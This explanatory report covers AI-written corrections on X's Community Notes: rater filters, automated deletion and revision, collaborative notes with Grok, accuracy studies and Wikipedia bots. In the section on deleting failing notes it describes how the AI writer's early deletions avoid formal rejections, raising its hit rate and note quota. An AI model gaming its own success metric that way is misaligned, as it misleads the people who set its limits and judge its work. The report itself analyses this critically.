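| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

The shifts are average squared changes in standardised scores, so the table doesn't show how many notes would have disappeared. The gain on X may also be smaller, because the equal-weight model used for comparison, unlike X, does not drop raters below 0.66. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could build a good reputation before misusing it, and that a coordinated group can move the scores that define quality.

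### Judging raters by other raters

X's filter and the sensitivity model both judge raters by outcomes that raters themselves produced. Someone who checks the source of a polished but false note and votes against it ends up with a worse record if the note succeeds. A perfect fact-checker passes X's cut-off only if the consensus is right on at least 66 percent of the decided notes they rated in time. The consensus is probably that accurate on many subjects. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about COVID vaccines to be accurate. The rater most at risk is a specialist in a subject the crowd often gets wrong, whose dissent is especially valuable.

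Goyal and colleagues reply that their model attributes political disagreement to viewpoint and doesn't penalise it. If an expert spotted a flaw that others missed, the model would give that expert more weight once later raters agreed. But the study does not test whether later raters would agree.

Platforms test paid reviewers with cases that experts have already settled. X could similarly have experts judge a few hundred notes, then compare their verdicts with the votes of the raters it keeps and the raters it drops. If both groups agreed with the experts equally often, the filter that drops raters would be measuring conformity, not quality. The experts would not decide whether any note appears, which should soften Li and colleagues' objection that many people distrust top-down fact-checking. X would still have to choose the experts, and Goyal and colleagues warn that truth labels tend to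 draw criticism from one political camp or the other. X could sensibly start with notes about simple facts, such as the date of a video.

X already collects ratings from random samples of users, as in Laprevotte's test, and could measure raters against these samples instead of the ordinary verdicts. A coordinated group can't target a note if its members don't choose what they rate, and it would no longer matter that heavy raters tend to follow the same authors. But people picked at random can share a misconception, or skip the source, as easily as volunteers can, so X would still need expert checks to find errors that most people make.

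### Whether AI should rate notes

X has ruled out using AI to rate notes. In July 2025 Keith Coleman said that AI models "make mistakes, they hallucinate things, they can be biased", as quoted in TheWrap's *X Says AI Will Create, But Never Rate, Community Notes*. AI raters would also weaken bridging's assumption that each vote is a separate person's judgement, because hundreds of accounts running on one model could amount to a single opinion. AI raters could share the blind spots of the crowd they learned from, or of the AI note writers they judged.

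However, AI raters would ease the shortage of votes, and they can open every source, which a hurried volunteer may not do. AI filters already discard most of the Community Writer's drafts, so keeping AI out of the vote protects little beyond the final approval, and the entry rules alone can't keep it out.

Li and colleagues suggest using AI to reduce raters' work without giving it a vote. When a false claim or old video reappears in a new post, AI could find the note that people have already approved and attach it again. Because a bad match would put a correct note under the wrong post, they raise the possibility of letting users vote down the match separately from the note.

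The case against counting AI votes towards approval seems stronger, mainly because the votes would not be independent. AI could be more useful for checking the raters. It could compare approved notes with their sources and send the doubtful ones to experts, who would see where raters tend to go wrong. This would provide evidence from outside the vote, as long as X did not train the checker on raters' verdicts.

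## How published corrections are revised, withdrawn and locked

For two weeks after someone submits a note, raters can give it helpful status and later take that status away. Its writer can delete it or propose a better version. For AI-written notes, software makes many of the writer's decisions, some of them within minutes.

### Deleting notes that are failing

X's Community Writer can delete its notes before raters finish judging them. Every 60 seconds it collects the latest ratings, and a program that Miller and colleagues call the Deletion Model estimates whether each note will reach helpful status. If that is unlikely, the software deletes the note. It can do this after three or four ratings if the model is highly confident, and it applies its standard threshold from the fifth rating. Formal rejection generally takes at least five ratings, so the software deletes many notes before they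 have a verdict.

The model uses the number of "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful" votes and the reasons raters gave. It counts these separately for raters with positive, neutral and negative viewpoints, so it can treat three "not helpful" votes from one side differently from three spread across viewpoints. X trained it on snapshots of older notes taken during their first 30 ratings, because X applies it to notes at that stage.

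The main purpose of deleting a note is to save volunteers' time, since raters no longer see it. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes, but its notes received only 22 percent of all ratings, partly because of these deletions.

Deleting notes can also raise the writer's quota. A deleted note still counts in the total when X calculates the hit rate, but a note deleted early enough is never formally rejected. The writer in the earlier example had 18 helpful and 3 rejected notes out of 100, which gave it a hit rate of 15 percent and a quota of 200 notes a day. If its software had deleted those three notes before raters rejected them, the hit rate would be 18 percent and the quota could rise to 380. Only AI writers with a net 100 helpful notes in the past 90 days can see live ratings, so newer competitors can't easily do the same.

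Wrong deletions are hard to detect because a deleted note stops collecting the votes that might have saved it. X could leave up a small random share of the notes the model would delete and count how many succeed.

### Second attempts

If a Community Writer note has not reached helpful status, the software repeats the whole writing process for that post after one hour and again after three. By then a news report or an official statement may have appeared.

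Another filter, the Revision Rejector, compares the new draft with the old one. Additions should bring in a new claim, a better source or a stronger argument, and cuts should make the note shorter, clearer or more correct. The filter also considers how similar the two texts are. In the four weeks that Miller and colleagues studied, the software redrafted notes for 35,993 posts but submitted a new one on only 1,363 of them, and 78 of those posts gained a helpful note. This success rate of 5.7 percent is lower than the 7.9 to 10.5 percent for first attempts, as expected for posts where one note has already done poorly. The strict filter seems right, since each new version needs volunteers to read and vote again.

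These queues leave out posts whose note has already reached helpful status. Once the public can see a note, what happens to it depends almost entirely on raters.

### Notes that appear and then vanish

Raters withdraw a large share of the notes they publish. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2 percent) later lost helpful status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics, and from posts by verified users and people with many followers.

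Publishing a note attracts new voters. The number of ratings rose by 39 percent when a note appeared, and by 90 percent for notes that later vanished. Raters whose past votes resembled those of the note's writer became more favourable, while raters with the opposite record became more hostile. This second group cast only 8 percent of the votes in the four hours before and after publication, but when the researchers reran X's code without it, the scores of the vanished notes rose most. They conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarised or strategic voting and less because of poor quality.

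Their evidence doesn't fully support this. Chuai and colleagues examined the quality of the websites that the notes cited, but did not check whether the notes themselves were accurate. Removing a note's likely opponents also tends to raise its score whether the note is good or bad, and bridging is supposed to count those opponents. Some notes probably passed because the first people to see them happened to like them, and the system is meant to withdraw such notes after a wider group has voted.

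Oddly, the notes that disappeared also gained more net support after publication than the notes that stayed up. This may be because X's formula can attribute a rush of approval from one side to the note's viewpoint instead of its helpfulness.

Some withdrawals follow organised campaigns. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note on a post in which the account Shadow of Ezra claimed, without support, that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. The note reached helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it "not helpful", and about a day later it lost that status. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show how many subscribers voted or whether the note would have lost its status anyway.

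### When the facts change after the lock

X locks a note's status after two weeks, according to its guide for contributors, as quoted in a note preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2023). Later votes don't change whether readers see the note, so a campaign can't remove an old note months later and raters don't have to keep defending it.

However, a locked note can become false. Suppose a note says, correctly, that officials have reported no deaths in a train crash, and a passenger dies in hospital three weeks later. X lets contributors delete their own notes, but the writer would have to notice the news. X's staff have promised not to edit notes. Anyone could propose a new note, but it would need about ten ratings of its own on a post that few people still read. The Community Writer's tools would help little, because the Deletion Model responds to ratings and the second revision attempt comes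 after three hours, long before the death. The lock also keeps a disputed note hidden if an investigation confirms it a month later.

Most people who see a post see it in its first few days, so an outdated note usually does limited damage. The damage would grow if X adopted Li and colleagues' idea of automatically reattaching approved notes when an old claim returns, because an outdated note could then spread to new posts. X would need to recheck the facts before each reuse, and it could let users with new evidence ask to reopen a locked note.

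### Whether readers find out

Since 2023 X has notified people who engaged with a post that later received a note. In July 2026 Elon Musk announced that X would also send users a chat message when a post they interacted with "is corrected", according to Social Media Today. By August the messages were going out from an account called @NoteUpdates, according to *"إكس" تنبّه عند التفاعل مع المنشورات المزيفة* on the Saudi news site Akhbaar24.

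As X and Musk describe them, these alerts go out when a note appears but not when it is withdrawn. If notes still disappear as often as they did up to 2024, nearly a third of the notes that people are alerted to will later disappear, and those people may never find out. People who read the post without liking, sharing or replying to it get no alert at all.

Readers who notice that a note has disappeared may misunderstand why. The contributor who quoted X's guide in 2023 was explaining that another note had not been deleted but was "simply not shown anymore". X already knows whom it alerted, so it could send those people a second message. The message would have to say why the note disappeared, because readers have very different reasons to reconsider a false note that its writer deleted and a true note that raters stopped agreeing on.

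### Collaborative notes

Collaborative notes, which X began testing in February 2026 according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, let people change a note's wording through an AI. De and colleagues describe the process step by step:

1. A contributor with a strong record of helpful notes flags a post. Grok reads the post, the comments, any pictures or video and any existing notes, and then writes a draft.
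2. Automated checks reject drafts that are not in English, look like spam, are oddly written or score poorly on a language model's estimate of accuracy. The software tries up to ten more times before giving up.
3. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. X's scoring program runs once there are five ratings.
4. The AI considers whether the story has changed, which suggestions to adopt and whether a new version would differ enough to be worth publishing. It replaces a rejected version readily. A version with helpful status is much harder to replace unless it turns out to be inaccurate.
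5. X tells contributors whether the AI accepted their suggestions, and the new version goes to raters as a separate note. The status locks after two weeks without changes.

The text of an ordinary note stays the same even when the news develops, so checking whether the story has changed is an improvement. However, the check helps only until the correction is locked.

De and colleagues collected every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026, which gave them 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts and 211,850 pieces of feedback. Most of the feedback was ratings, and about 10,500 pieces were written suggestions. A language model sorted the suggestions by purpose, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators:

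| What the suggestion does | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes a claim in the note | 40.1% | The full clip shows that she meant something else |
| Comments on the programme's rules or on whether a note is needed | 21.4% | "Note not needed" |
| Asks for or adds context | 15.7% | Explain how net worth differs from cash |
| Criticises a source | 7.3% | Wikipedia is not reliable enough |
| Makes a personal or moral judgement | 6.7% | The note defends a bad person |
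| Objects to AI writing notes | 4.8% | "Stop doing AI notes" |
| Edits the wording or layout | 4.1% | Put the sources on a new line |

The AI adopted 37.7 percent of the criticisms of sources and 31.3 percent of the edits, but only 4 percent of the objections to AI and 1.2 percent of the value judgements. Nearly half of all suggestions contained neither a link nor a checkable claim, so a high rejection rate is partly justified. De and colleagues measured adoption by running X's prompt on Grok, which defaults to "no" in unclear cases, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

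### Better versions, few successes

On average, raters scored the final version of a collaborative note significantly higher than the first, though scores often fell from one version to the next. Notes with seven or more versions improved most. De and colleagues also examined 285 revisions in which the AI had adopted at least one suggestion and the versions before and after both had scores. Adopting a challenge to the note's main claim was associated with an extra gain of 0.085, which is substantial given that a note needs a score of 0.40 to be shown. Suggestions from very active raters were associated with larger gains, and suggestions from people at the political extremes with smaller ones.

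De and colleagues plausibly credit human feedback for the improvement, but their study had no comparison group in which Grok rewrote its draft without suggestions. A second attempt might be better anyway, particularly because the system replaces rejected versions most readily and a very low score has plenty of room to rise. X could test this by withholding the suggestions from Grok on a random sample of notes.

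Despite the gains, only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes reached helpful status, well below the rate for notes written by people or AI alone. The researchers attribute this mainly to a lack of ratings. The typical collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, barely enough for the scoring program to run and about half the number a note needs to be shown.

Revising a note makes the shortage of ratings worse, because X treats every version as a new note and doesn't carry over votes from earlier versions. Where a note had at least two versions, only 40.9 percent of the people who rated the first also rated the second, and by the fifth version 21.7 percent remained. An improved note can therefore be further from publication than the version it replaced.

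Most participants are experienced. About 83 percent had already earned the right to write notes, and they had cast an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes. They were also more polarised, which makes agreement harder to reach.

Still, the few successes matter. About two-thirds of the posts with a helpful collaborative note had no other helpful note.

### An AI decides which criticism counts

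Grok determines which objections change a collaborative note, although people decide whether the note appears. If Grok rejects a correct objection, the contributor who raised it can vote against the note or write a separate one, but can't change the text. The system may therefore repeat an error that a person has already pointed out.

Some criticism is also hard to address by rewriting a note. More than a fifth of suggestions concerned the programme's rules or whether the post needed a note, and Grok rarely acted on them. When it did, the score rose by about as much as when it adopted a factual challenge. This is a reason to check the suggestions Grok rejects or ignores, although the ones it adopted may simply have been the most sensible.

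De and colleagues suggest basing these choices partly on which kinds of suggestion have improved notes before, rather than leaving them entirely to a language model. Templates could steer contributors towards useful suggestions. Relying on past score gains would make decisions more predictable, but it would also favour what raters like, and an unusual factual correction could still be rejected. People also need to review a sample of rejected suggestions, especially those that come with a source.

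They propose addressing the shortage of votes by notifying earlier raters about new versions, making it clearer that written suggestions are optional, and encouraging newer contributors to take part. They would also carry votes forward to new versions. If ten people rate the first version and four return, each moving from "somewhat helpful" to "helpful", the program could estimate that the other six would have moved similarly.

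This would save many votes, but the four who return may include people pleased that Grok used their advice. The new version may also contain a false sentence that the other six never saw. Carrying votes forward seems safe when only the wording changes, but much riskier when the revision adds a factual claim.

### Merging notes people have already written

An earlier method, described in *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), uses software to merge competing human-written notes on a post when none has reached helpful status. In one example, Joe Biden had promised to cancel medical debt if re-elected. One proposed note said that a president lacks the power to do so, and another mentioned a plan to remove medical debt from credit reports. The merged note, or Supernote, included both points and their sources.

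The software writes 100 candidate notes from different combinations of the existing notes. It discards those that are biased, speculative or too long, and those with broken links or links absent from the original notes. A model trained on 2.1 million past ratings then predicts how a random group of raters would vote on each remaining candidate. X's scoring formula turns these predictions into scores, and the software selects the highest-scoring candidate. On past posts, this method identified real raters' highest-scoring note 70 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as guessing would.

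The researchers recruited 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 12 posts from a set of 100, without knowing which was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2 percent of the time. In a second test, 20 people compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates from the same software and chose the Supernote 61.5 percent of the time, so the simulated jury improves on merging alone.

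The 75.2 percent probably overstates how well the method would do on X. The researchers used only posts for which the simulated jury had predicted that the Supernote would beat the existing notes and pass X's threshold. They also left out videos and long posts, and the participants were paid survey-takers. Under X's formula, the Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24, both below the 0.40 needed for publication, though each note had only about five ratings.

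Limiting the software to existing links makes it harder for the AI to invent a source, but the filters did not check whether a source supported the merged text. If two contributors make the same mistake, the Supernote can repeat it in more neutral language. X would also have to share credit for a successful Supernote fairly among contributors, because those who get none may stop writing the notes that the software needs.

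## How accurate and helpful AI-written corrections are

Accuracy, raters' approval and effect on readers need separate evidence, because a true note can fail to win approval and an approved note may not change any reader's mind. X publishes its ratings, so researchers have studied approval closely. They know much less about how often AI-written notes are true, and hardly anything about how these notes affect readers.

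### A field test on the same posts

Li and Bakker, two MIT researchers, made the most careful comparison of approval for AI and human notes. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI note writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Grok gathered evidence from the web and X, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The software wrote no note for 29.0 percent of the posts it received because people probably wouldn't find them misleading, and for another 6.9 percent because it lacked evidence. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, but only 814 posts had both AI and human notes. The analysis used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters and left out notes by other AI writers.

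| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached helpful status | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

Human writers had a larger share of their notes published than AI writers did, though raters also rejected more of them. But the AI notes were usually posted later and received fewer ratings, and X's core formula gives lower scores to notes with fewer ratings. Of two equally popular notes, one with 51 ratings can pass the threshold for publication while one with 22 falls short.

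To get around this, Li and Bakker compared individual ratings on X's scale from 0 to 1. They estimated that a rater in the political middle rates an AI note 0.104 higher than a human note. When they adjusted for differences between posts instead of differences between notes, the gap was 0.066.

They describe the AI notes as better rated across the political spectrum. That is true of the simple averages, but the size of the advantage varies a lot. In a version of their model with three groups of raters, it was 0.098 among neutral raters, 0.095 on the left and only 0.012 on the right. Their main model gives a curve:

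AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087v − 0.190v²

Here v is the rater's viewpoint, where negative values are left-leaning. The advantage is 0.100 at −0.5 and 0.013 at 0.5. The curve drops below zero beyond about 0.55, so strongly right-leaning raters would prefer the human notes. A curve this simple is least reliable at its ends, but the weak advantage among right-leaning raters still matters because the system requires agreement from both sides.

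Li and Bakker also reran X's scoring code using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18. With so few ratings, only 2.40 percent of the AI notes and 1.89 percent of the human notes reached helpful status, a difference that could be due to chance.

The clearest comparison comes from people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. They gave both notes the same rating 71.0 percent of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8 percent of the time and preferred the human note 13.2 percent of the time. Some of them may have learned the facts from one note before judging the other, and the public data don't show which they read first. The comparison also covers only posts for which the software wrote a note, so it doesn't measure how raters would have judged AI notes on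 the posts it skipped. Within those limits, raters found this AI writer's notes about as good as human notes and probably slightly better.

### What raters liked and disliked

Raters can tick reasons for their votes. On posts with both kinds of note, Li and Bakker found these average shares:

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| *Among favourable or mixed ratings* | | |
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
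| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| *Among unfavourable or mixed ratings* | | |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |

"Incorrect" is the rating that comes closest to judging whether a note is true, and the difference in that rating could easily be due to chance. The clearest weakness of the AI notes was that the software took jokes, satire and opinions literally. The R Street Institute describes a similar failure, in which a note correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there, so the note didn't correct anything in it.

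The AI notes cited more established sources than the human notes did. They cited Reuters 7.7 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for human notes, and X itself 4.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.7 percent. Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets for factual reporting. On a scale from 0 to 5, the AI notes' sources averaged 3.48 and the human notes' sources 3.21. The ratings covered only 57.9 percent of the links in AI notes and 38.4 percent of those in human notes. They also don't measure whether a note reports its source accurately.

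The AI notes had their largest advantage on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. They had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and the software had no tool for reverse image search. This casts doubt on the R Street Institute's inference that AI has a natural advantage in detecting altered media. The institute based this on AI writers flagging altered media in 39.4 percent of their notes, compared with 13.3 percent for people, but those figures don't show how often the flags were correct.

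### Why success rates differ

The R Street Institute, a think tank that uses its results to argue against European-style regulation of platforms, studied 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI accounts had written 31,464 of them. On helpful status, its result is the reverse of Li and Bakker's:

| Study | Notes counted | AI success | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | All notes on posts their writer chose | 13.1% | 18.0% |
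| R Street Institute | All notes on X | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street Institute | Only notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the reversal. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people can write notes on any post. Li and Bakker's set consisted of flagged posts, and people's notes succeeded twice as often there as on X in general.

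An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI and human notes are equally good, and each succeeds 18 percent of the time on flagged posts and 6 percent of the time elsewhere. If AI writes only on flagged posts, its success rate is 18 percent. If people write a quarter of their notes on flagged posts, their success rate is 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 6, or 9 percent. The R Street Institute found almost exactly this gap, which in the example arises without any difference in quality. The institute also found that AI had a higher success rate on every main topic, including politics (15.8 percent against 5.7), but within each topic people may still have written on posts where notes were less likely to succeed.

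Humans and AI writers also write different kinds of notes. Humans classified the post as not misleading in 17.6 percent of their notes, a classification AI writers cannot make. The institute also pooled 24 AI accounts of very uneven quality, while Li and Bakker tested one.

The 88.8 percent figure leaves out about 80 percent of the AI notes and 87 percent of the human ones, because they never got a verdict. It covers only notes that attracted enough attention and did not divide raters, so it is not an accuracy rate. The institute uses each writer's verdict rate to project that 6,193 of 7,040 little-rated AI notes would succeed if more people rated them. This assumes the ignored notes are as good as the rated ones, but raters may have skipped some of them because the post hardly needed a correction.

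According to X's own figures for June 2026, reported by Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of helpful ones, while using 22 percent of ratings. Its notes were therefore helpful about 1.6 times as often as those of all other writers combined, and it produced about 3.8 times as many helpful notes per rating. Part of the per-rating advantage comes from deleting weak notes early, which saves ratings but doesn't improve the remaining notes.

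Miller and colleagues also compare success among "stable" notes, meaning those that have a verdict, were deleted by their writer, or collected a minimum number of ratings. Among these notes, the Community Writer did better than other AI writers, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

### AI's share of visible notes

AI writers' share of the notes that readers see has grown very quickly:

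| Period | AI share of visible notes | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 5 to 10% a day | CJR |
| December 2025 | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | about 18% | Indicator |
| Early February 2026 | about 22.9% | Indicator |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3%, from eight accounts | Indicator |
| June 2026 | 52%, from the Community Writer alone | Miller and colleagues |

The R Street Institute's figure of 13.9 percent is lower than most of these because it is an average over seven months, including the first weeks, when AI writers had barely started. In February, Indicator expected AI to write half of all notes by December, but AI reached that share in May.

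It is less clear how many of these notes people would have written anyway. In June, 42 percent of the posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note, liked it and saw no need for another. But people may never have seen the post, or might have written a note later if the AI had not been first. According to the R Street Institute, people kept writing roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew, which suggests that AI was mostly adding to human notes rather than replacing them, at least until March. X could find out by withholding AI notes from a random sample of posts and counting how many get a human one.

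When one system writes half of the visible notes, its recurring mistakes spread much further than any single volunteer's, so its accuracy should be checked directly.

### Who has checked the facts

No published study appears to have had experts check a representative sample of the AI-written notes on X. In the closest alternative, a review published in CJR in November 2025, journalists at Columbia's Tow Center found numerous AI notes that were wrong or missed crucial context, including one that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term. Raters kept the examples about Trump from appearing. The AI writer that had misdated the Boston protest video later posted a new note that acknowledged the mistake and included a screenshot of the old one. The journalists did not report what share of the notes they checked was wrong.

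Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID vaccines, but it was published before X allowed AI note writers, so it covers only notes by human volunteers on one medical subject. They also mention an AI fact-checking system that experts evaluated, though its developers did not test it on a live platform.

Other researchers have used language models as judges, which is cheap but has a narrower scope. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a paper on health misinformation, has GPT-4.1 compare a note with passages from its sources and judge whether the note distorts any of them, for example by misquoting a study. This method can't detect when a note accurately repeats a flawed study.

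*GitSearch* (Singh, Jaidka and Kan, 2026) describes a test in which a model compares an AI note with a human note that raters found helpful. The model scores the AI note from 1 to 5 on "fact alignment", largely according to how well its facts match those in the human note. An AI note could therefore score well by repeating an error in the human note, or lose marks by correcting it.

A proper check would randomly sample AI and human notes on the same posts. Experts would then judge, without knowing who wrote each note, whether each claim is true and whether the source supports it. The sample should include notes that raters rejected or ignored, because published notes alone would show how well the writers and raters work together but not how often the software makes mistakes.

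### What professional fact-checkers expect

*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) reports interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers whose organisations operate in 41 countries. The interviews took place between May and September 2025, largely before AI notes went live, so the participants were mostly predicting how these notes would turn out, based on using similar tools in their own work.

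Many people were open to AI-written corrections and thought AI could draft notes, summarise evidence, find existing fact-checks and combine several contributors' points. They worried about invented sources, bias and confident but wrong prose. One person pointed out that companies build these systems in one part of the world and use them everywhere, so the software can misread local politics or language. Most wanted a person to supervise the result, and one said that "AI alone should not decide what is true or false."

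They were more critical of Community Notes itself, which one called "a good idea that has been badly implemented". They would give volunteers simple, low-stakes claims, such as old photographs presented as new, and leave contested or dangerous claims to professionals. Bozkurt and colleagues develop this idea into a design in which AI sorts the claims and volunteers can pass difficult ones to experts.

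Fact-checkers have an interest in this division of labour, since platforms are replacing them with volunteers and software, but it does fit some of the evidence. Li and Bakker's AI writer did best where good sources already existed, and AI writers often cite Reuters, Snopes, AFP and PolitiFact, whose staff have done the original checking. The weak point is the sorting, because if AI decides which claims are simple, a dangerous claim that it misreads may not reach an expert unless a volunteer notices.

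### Finding facts during an election

DiResta's experience with an AI note writer for the US midterms shows how much the software depends on facts that someone else has already established. Several models sort posts, draft notes and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before raters see it, a human step that the Community Writer lacks.

Software can check claims about polling hours or identification rules fairly easily unless the official website blocks it, as many state and local sites do. Officials may also answer a rumour on Facebook or X, where people can read the reply but software often can't.

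Breaking rumours are harder for AI to correct because there may be no source to rely on until somebody finds out what happened. When a video seems to show a poll worker destroying ballots, for example, local officials are too busy on election day to publish explanations. The software can't phone the polling station to check, and it can't assume the rumour is false, because some turn out to be true. In 2020 a federal agency, CISA, ran a "Rumor Control" page that answered viral claims quickly, which is the kind of source an AI note writer needs. Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that human notes often do best on fast-moving subjects.

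A well-sourced note may never appear, as happened with corrections to the Los Angeles vote-count rumour that DiResta studied. An AI writer that concentrates on claims like that one can be accurate and still have a very low success rate. In the R Street Institute's data, AI notes on politics reached helpful status more often than human ones, perhaps because their tone is more neutral, but about 84 percent of the AI notes still had not reached it.

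### What the notes do to readers

Research on notes gives some reason for optimism. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average. In the review *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), however, Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues consider the data insufficient. They cite evidence that notes lead authors to delete misleading posts, but also that notes attract angry replies and can bring the noted account more attention and followers. All of this research covers the period before AI note writers.

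An earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), tested AI fact-checks on readers. Participants saw 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Information from the AI could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The model was much weaker than today's and the study predates AI-written notes, so it is mainly a warning against showing readers unscreened AI verdicts.

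Nobody seems to have measured whether an AI-written note on X persuades readers more or less than a human one. The Community Writer's notes received 55 percent of views of helpful notes in June, but that shows only how many people could have read them. The R Street Institute could not study the effect because X's public note data don't include likes or reposts. It suggests tracking engagement with posts before and after a note appears and comparing it with engagement with similar posts that have no note. Researchers could compare AI and human notes the same way if the notes appeared equally early.

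Researchers would also need to test whether it matters that readers know who wrote a note. X labels AI notes on the rating form and on each note's detail page, so someone who reads only the text under a post may not realise that the note is AI-written.

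## Automated edits on Wikipedia and Grokipedia

On Community Notes, people have to approve an AI-written correction before the public sees it. Wikipedia instead lets approved software change articles immediately and relies on people to notice and undo its mistakes. Undoing a change is easy because Wikipedia keeps every old version of a page. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* explains that users can undo, or "revert", any change, whether a person or a program made it.

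Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, also lets software act first. But its readers can't revert anything and can only ask Grok, the model that wrote the article, to change it.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits under its own account. Its operator files a public request describing the task, and other editors can comment. Volunteers who specialise in bots usually allow a limited number of trial edits and inspect them before approving or refusing the request. The operator's username stays attached to the bot, and the operator has to answer complaints about it. If the bot malfunctions, an administrator can block it as they would a vandal.

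### What a false-positive rate means in practice

ClueBot NG, which went through its trials in 2010, reverts vandalism. It uses a neural network trained on edits that people have labelled as vandalism or constructive. The bot scores each new edit and reverts those above a threshold. Each revert appears in the page's history under the bot's name, with a way to report a mistake.

The developers first decide what share of good edits they are willing to revert by mistake, then find the threshold that produces that share. If they accept 0.25 percent and test on 10,000 good edits, they choose a threshold that 25 of those edits score above. When an editor complained about reverts of good-faith edits in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the reply was that such errors were essentially inevitable and that people generally accepted a rate of 0.25 percent in exchange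 for removing so much vandalism. The developers later lowered the rate to 0.1 percent, which by their own estimate cut the share of vandalism the bot caught from about 55 to about 40 percent.

Suppose the bot checks 100,000 edits a day, of which 5,000 are vandalism (these volumes are invented):

| | Rate of 0.25% | Rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Good edits wrongly reverted | 238 | 95 |
| Vandalism reverted | 2,750 | 2,000 |
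| Vandalism left for people to find | 2,250 | 3,000 |
| Precision | 92% | 95% |

The lower rate prevents the bot from wrongly reverting 143 good edits a day but leaves volunteers 750 more acts of vandalism to find. Even at a rate of 0.1 percent, about one in 22 of the bot's reverts in the example is wrong, because the rate applies to the 95,000 good edits and not to the bot's reverts. If vandalism fell to 1,000 edits a day, the bot would wrongly revert 99 good edits and correctly revert 400 bad ones, so one revert in five would be a mistake at the same setting.

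### Scores that direct volunteers

Software can also score edits and leave the decision to people. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has offered such scores since 2015 through a service called ORES. Volunteers can use them to review the edits most likely to be damaging first.

Automated filtering can greatly reduce the number of edits that people have to check. *Wikidata revert model's precision and recall*, an entry in the foundation's engineering tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, describes an early test on Wikidata, a database that anyone can edit. A threshold of 0.93 selected 100 of 10,000 edits, and these contained all the vandalism as far as the tester could tell. Wikidata was receiving about 80,000 human edits a day at the time, so volunteers would have had about 800 to check. Published results for a Wikidata classifier were more modest, with 89 percent of vandalism caught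 and the workload reduced by 98 percent, which would leave about 1,600 edits a day.

That classifier relied heavily on who made an edit and little on its context. This is efficient if vandals are mostly new or anonymous users, but it puts newcomers' good edits at a disadvantage.

When someone reports a wrong revert and a reviewer agrees, the edit can be added to the training data for the next version of the model as an example of a good edit. Reverts are a less reliable source of examples because, as GroupLens points out, they can reflect a disagreement, a simple mistake, a temporary edit or a change in Wikipedia's practices. A model trained to treat every reverted edit as damage will learn to classify some of these edits as damage too. And if a volunteer trusts a high score and reverts a good edit, the revert seems to confirm the score. The Wikidata test started from reverted edits, but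 its plan included a search for damage that nobody had reverted.

### When the bot goes down, and whom it drives away

The best-known study of these effects, *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013), examined four periods in early 2011 when ClueBot NG was down for days or weeks. The time it took to revert edits almost doubled. People and other tools eventually reverted the damage, so the bot mainly shortened the time that readers were exposed to it. Wikipedia may have fewer human patrollers per bot now, so this backup might not work as well today.

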